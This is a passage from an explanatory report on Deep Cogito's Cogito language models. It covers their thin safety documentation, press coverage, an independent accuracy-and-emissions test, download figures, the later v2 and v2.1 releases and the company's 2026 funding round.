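Further training can change both a model's abilities and what it refuses to do, so Meta's safety tests of Llama do not establish whether Deep Cogito's models derived from it are safe. Meta advises developers to test and tune the model for safety in their own applications. It also expects them to add other safeguards, such as Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters prompts and responses, especially in agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. In its launch announcement, Deep Cogito recommended its models for agents but did not suggest any safeguards.

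A proper test of a hybrid model would have to cover both modes. *SafeRBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, compares the two modes in Alibaba's later Qwen3 family. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, thinking before answering made responses riskier. In mid-sized models it lowered the risk and led to more refusals, but in the largest, with 235 billion parameters, the risk rose again. *SafeRBench* attributes the last result to a tendency to help with everything, which made unsafe answers easier to act on. Cogito's training was different, so its models may not follow this pattern. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published refusal or harmfulness test of any Cogito v1 model in either mode.

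### How much documentation was reasonable?

Five small derivative models arguably needed little safety documentation. Anyone could already download Llama and Qwen, including the base checkpoints without refusal training, so the Cogito models probably added little to what a malicious user could do. Meta had also reported that it detected no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors from Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost six times the size of Cogito 70B. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises that statement as vague and describes safety reporting by open-weight developers as worse than that of their closed competitors. On that account, Deep Cogito, a small company, was following a poor industry norm.

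The case for more documentation is based on the company's plans. Deep Cogito expected to release models of up to 671 billion parameters within weeks or months, said it was working towards superintelligence, and promised to open-source everything it made. A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. If IDA worked as the company hoped, its models would also become harder for people to supervise with each round. It would make sense to develop safety tests while the models were still too weak for a mistake to do much damage.

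The v1 models' low added risk is a good reason not to demand elaborate weapons testing, but it does less to justify leaving out basic information that a business would need, such as how often Cogito 8B gives dangerous medical advice. The original cards did not even include a warning. LM Studio's *Community Model> cogito v1 preview qwen 32B by Deepcogito*, a page for a redistributed copy of the 32B model, includes a general disclaimer that such models can produce harmful, inaccurate or deceptive content.

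A basic refusal test would have taken few resources. Running 300 prompts through five models in two modes produces 3,000 responses, which a small team could grade using another model and some manual checks. By July 2025, Deep Cogito reported having run over a thousand training experiments.

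## From April 2025 to 2026: press coverage, outside tests and the company's later claims

Early press coverage relied mostly on Deep Cogito's own announcement. VentureBeat described the company as on a quest to build superintelligence. It quoted Arora's claim on X that the models were "the strongest open models at their scale" and reported the company's benchmark scores in detail, including the weak results in mathematics. It quoted no outside expert and did not ask whether the training method could lead to superintelligence.

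VentureBeat also wrongly credited IDA for Cogito 3B scoring higher in reasoning mode than in standard mode. The gap only shows that the model answers better when it writes out its thinking first, as many models trained in other ways do.

SiliconANGLE was more careful. It attributed the performance claims to the company, called the comparison with Llama 3.3 an internal test and did not mention superintelligence. It relied on TechCrunch for the founders' backgrounds. Neither VentureBeat nor SiliconANGLE mentioned the 2018 proposal, or that the name IDA came from research on human supervision. ETCentric's *Deep Cogito Is Out of Stealth with Hybrid Reasoning Models* (2025) contrasted IDA with the "mixture of experts approach" that Meta used for Llama 4. But mixture of experts is a network design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. A developer can apply IDA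 to such a model, as Deep Cogito did that July.

### Online discussion and downloads

Comment from alignment researchers is hard to find. The v1 models appear to have no substantial threads on LessWrong, a forum where many of those researchers write, or on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The lack of threads is weak evidence of what anyone thought of the work, because five small models built on other companies' checkpoints were easy to overlook in the week Meta released Llama 4, and some discussion took place elsewhere.

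Clay, who writes the Clay-Atlas blog, came across Cogito on Reddit. In *Personal Interpretation of Cogito Trained with Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)*, Clay (2025) describes testing it on a task that required answering questions from retrieved documents. The model combined information from several sources and did not invent facts when the relevant material was available. Of the other models Clay had tested, only Google's Gemma 3 did as well without further training. Clay could not see how the procedure in the 2018 paper would produce such strong reasoning or a switch between two modes. Clay suspected that the company had changed the procedure and hoped for a more detailed paper. Clay also thought it too early to say whether IDA was better than distillation from a larger model.

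The Hugging Face discussion page for the largest model, *cogito-v1-preview-llama-70B*, had only four visible threads about a year after the release. Users asked practical questions in two of them, and in another a user asked why the company had not used Llama 3.3. In the title of the fourth, a user called the model "dumb as a box of rocks" but not bad for creative work.

Download figures suggest wider use than the discussion does. The *cogito:latest* page on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, showed 279,400 downloads of the v1 family in August 2025. Ollama listed 1.7 million in March 2026 and 2 million by June. Downloads therefore averaged about 70,000 a month until August and about 200,000 a month from then until March.

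Download counts on Hugging Face are far smaller. In March 2026, Deep Cogito's collection page showed about 7,900 recent downloads across all five models. The 32B model accounted for 5,260 of them, and the 70B model, the company's showpiece in April 2025, for only 174. The 14B model had 1,445 downloads in a month, according to a July 2026 copy of Deep Cogito's model card. One person or automated script can download a model many times, so these counts only roughly indicate use, and they don't measure quality.

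### An outside test of accuracy and emissions

Two researchers at Munich University of Applied Sciences ran the main independent test of the v1 models as part of a study of energy use. *Energy costs of communicating with AI* (Dauner and Socher, 2025) compared 14 systems with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Cogito 8B and 70B each counted as two systems, one for each mode.

The researchers took 500 questions from MMLU, 100 each in philosophy, world history, international law, abstract algebra and high school mathematics. Every system answered the full set twice. In the first phase, it chose from four options. Models in standard mode could reply with only a single word, while reasoning models could write as much as they needed. In the second phase, the systems got no options and could answer at any length. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, then graded each reply against the known answer.

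Dauner and Socher measured the electricity used on a single Nvidia A100 chip and converted it to carbon dioxide emissions at the global average of 480 grams per kilowatt-hour. The table gives the combined emissions for both phases.

| System | Multiple choice | Free response | Overall | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogito 70B, reasoning | 91.0% | 78.8% | 84.9% | 1,341 g |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 85.0% | 72.8% | 78.9% | 2,042 g |
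| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.2% | 75.0% | 77.6% | 427 g |
| Qwen 7B | 41.4% | 24.4% | 32.9% | 28 g |

Cogito 70B in reasoning mode was the most accurate system in both phases. It produced about three times the carbon emissions of Qwen2.5 72B, which gave concise answers, but 34% less than DeepSeek's model of the same size. That lower figure supports Deep Cogito's claim that its models reason well in relatively short chains. On some history questions, Cogito 70B skipped the thinking step.

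In standard mode, Cogito 70B answered 76.4% of the free-response questions correctly, 2.4 points less than in reasoning mode but more than DeepSeek's reasoning model. The gap between the two modes was much larger on multiple choice. Standard mode scored no higher than Qwen2.5 72B's 80.2%, so reasoning added at least 10.8 points. The one-word limit on multiple-choice answers probably explains much of that difference, because standard mode could also work through free-response problems in writing. On the multiple-choice questions, reasoning mode emitted 412 grams and standard mode 8 grams.

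The 8B model had the lowest emissions of any system on multiple-choice questions, at 1.25 grams in standard mode. On free-response questions, it emitted 56 grams in standard mode and 372 grams in reasoning mode, the latter almost as much as Qwen2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. One of its abstract algebra answers was 37,575 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). The model may have been repeating itself in a loop, a problem that Deep Cogito mentions in its model cards only for the 3B model.

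The 84.9% score is not directly comparable with the 91.0% that Deep Cogito reported for the same model and mode on MMLU. The full benchmark has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, while Dauner and Socher used 500 questions from five subjects, and two-fifths of those questions were on mathematics. Half of their score comes from answers the model wrote without seeing the options, which some MMLU questions depend on, and another model judged whether those answers were correct.

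Cogito also scored 91.0% on the multiple-choice questions in this test, but the exact match is a coincidence. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points either way, and the mix of subjects was different.

The free-response phase offers a small check on whether Cogito had merely become good at multiple-choice tests. Without the answer options, its score fell by 12.2 points, and so did the score of its closest rival, DeepSeek's model. Cogito therefore does not seem to have depended more on the options than DeepSeek's model did. The questions still came from a public benchmark that Deep Cogito had used itself, so the test could not show how well the model handles unfamiliar material.

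Dauner and Socher's study also could not show whether Cogito 70B had improved itself, because it, like Deep Cogito's own tests, compared only finished models from different developers. The results are good independent evidence that the model was strong for its size in mid-2025.

### Cogito v2 and the promised models

In April 2025 Deep Cogito promised to release larger models with 109, 400 and 671 billion parameters, and longer-trained versions of all five existing sizes, "in the coming weeks / months". It released the larger models on 31 July as part of Cogito v2, along with a new 70B model. The planned 400B mixture-of-experts model became a 405B model that uses all its parameters at once. Deep Cogito built the 671B model on a DeepSeek checkpoint and the other three on Llama.

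Deep Cogito does not seem to have released the updated small models. In March 2026 the files for all five v1 models on its collection page still dated from 8 April 2025. The company's later collections, Cogito v2 and v2.1, did not include a 3B, 8B, 14B or 32B model.

Deep Cogito made bolder claims for v2 than for v1. In April it had written of "an initial approach", but it now called superintelligence "fundamentally a tractable machine learning problem" and the new models "a strong proof of concept for self-improvement". It argued that most recent progress in reasoning had come from letting models search longer for an answer. It wanted to improve what it called the model's intuition, its ability to choose which line of thought to follow. A model with better intuition should be able to predict where its reasoning would lead without writing it all out.

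For the three Llama-based models, the company concentrated on distilling reasoning into standard mode to improve immediate answers. For the 671B model, it tried to improve both modes and gave a training signal on the thinking as well as the final answer. Such a signal can, for example, favour a chain of thought that reaches the correct result in 300 words over one that takes 2,000 after several false starts, whereas training that rewards only the result would treat them equally.

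Deep Cogito reported that the 671B model matched DeepSeek's updated R1 model with reasoning chains 60% shorter. That would benefit users, who pay for every token and wait for it to be generated. It is weaker evidence of self-improvement, because a developer can also shorten a model's reasoning by penalising length or training on concise examples. As in April, the company published no scores from successive rounds of training. It said the 671B model still fell short of the closed models o3 and Claude 4 Opus.

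Deep Cogito also reported that one of its v2 models had compared photographs of a duck and a lion in its written reasoning, although the company had not trained it on images. The underlying checkpoint could already process images, so the model had apparently applied reasoning learned from text to them. Deep Cogito had not tested this ability on any visual benchmark.

Deep Cogito said it had trained "all 8 Cogito models" for under $3.5 million. It had released nine models by then, five in April and four in July, but it probably counted the two 70B versions as one. VentureBeat compared the company's cost figure with the reported $100 million or more for some of OpenAI's leading models. That comparison is misleading because Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid for the most expensive stage, training the base checkpoints.

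VentureBeat again relied on the company's tests and quoted no independent evaluator. One of its examples was a question about whether a train travelling at 80 miles per hour could cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours. Cogito 671B gave the correct answer, no, in under 100 tokens, while DeepSeek R1 used over 200. This illustrates shorter reasoning on simple arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the method helps with problems that are hard for people.

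The software developer Simon Willison (2025) listed v2 among the day's releases on his blog. He wrote that the company's distinctive contribution seemed to be distilling reasoning into the models' parameters, which he described as demonstrating a form of self-improvement. He said he had not yet tried any of the models, so his comments are based on the announcement.

### Cogito v2.1 and its documentation

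On 19 November 2025, Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, a single model with 671 billion parameters, and called it "the best open-weight LLM by a US company". Deep Cogito said it trained its models through process supervision, which means giving feedback on the steps of a model's reasoning. The release post does not use the word "superintelligence" or the name IDA.

The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* pointed out that Deep Cogito had built the model from a Chinese company's checkpoint. Deep Cogito disclosed this in a footnote that dated the checkpoint to November 2024. The Decoder guessed that the checkpoint was R1-Lite, because DeepSeek did not release V3-Base until December. The European Open Source AI Index lists V3-Base, which seems more likely because it has the same number of parameters as Deep Cogito's model.

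According to the company's chart, v2.1 used an average of 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, compared with 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with v2, this is evidence of efficiency but does not show how the company achieved it. OpenRouter's *Cogito v2.1 671B* (2025), a listing on a service that gives developers access to many models, adds that the training used "self play with reinforcement learning". The listing mentions creative writing among the model's skills, but does not explain how a winner was decided when the model practised it. In Go, the rules decide the winner.

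The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose about their models, found few further details. Its entry on v2.1 notes that the training data and code are missing, that the model card mainly contains usage information, and that the release came with a blog post but no peer-reviewed paper. The entry wrongly describes Deep Cogito as "Snowflake, an AI platform provider", a different company, and wrongly dates the release to October. It covers only v2.1, but the v1 release had similar gaps.

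The new model had modest early use on Ollama, which offered it only through the cloud and showed 14,900 downloads about three weeks after its release. The Decoder reported that Deep Cogito planned smaller editions, but v2.1 671B was still the newest Cogito model nine months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026).

### The 2026 funding round

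On 26 August 2026 Deep Cogito announced that it had raised $43 million in a Series A round led by TQ Ventures, bringing its total funding to more than $56 million. Benchmark and South Park Commons invested again, and the new investors included the cybersecurity company Zscaler. Some startups with similar aims had raised far more that year, including Recursive Superintelligence with $650 million and Ineffable Intelligence with $1.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

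Deep Cogito now earns money from a platform that businesses use to build specialised models with their own data. Zscaler is both a customer and an investor. Deep Cogito planned to spend the new money on the platform business, a larger research team and more open-source models.

The training loop may work better on specialised tasks than on general ones. A security company, for example, may have records of which alerts were real attacks, which it can use to check a model's answers. But success on such tasks would not show that the loop works across all domains, which is what Deep Cogito claimed in 2025.

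The August coverage also makes the overseer's role less clear. SiliconANGLE explained that in reinforcement learning a second neural network gives the model feedback, and that Deep Cogito uses process supervision to grade individual steps. If the grader is a second model, it is an overseer in the sense of the original argument. Its mistakes could then limit what the trained model learns, unless the grader also improves or has an outside check.

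In its press release for the round, Deep Cogito calls itself a post-training research lab, lists IDA as one of its research directions and does not use the word "superintelligence". This is a marked change from April 2025, when the company began its description of itself with "we are building general superintelligence", but there is little sign that it has given up the goal. The same sentence was still on its Hugging Face profile in June 2026, two months before the funding announcement. The company had also left the word out of its v2.1 post in November 2025, when its careers page was advertising a job called "Technical Staff, Superintelligence".
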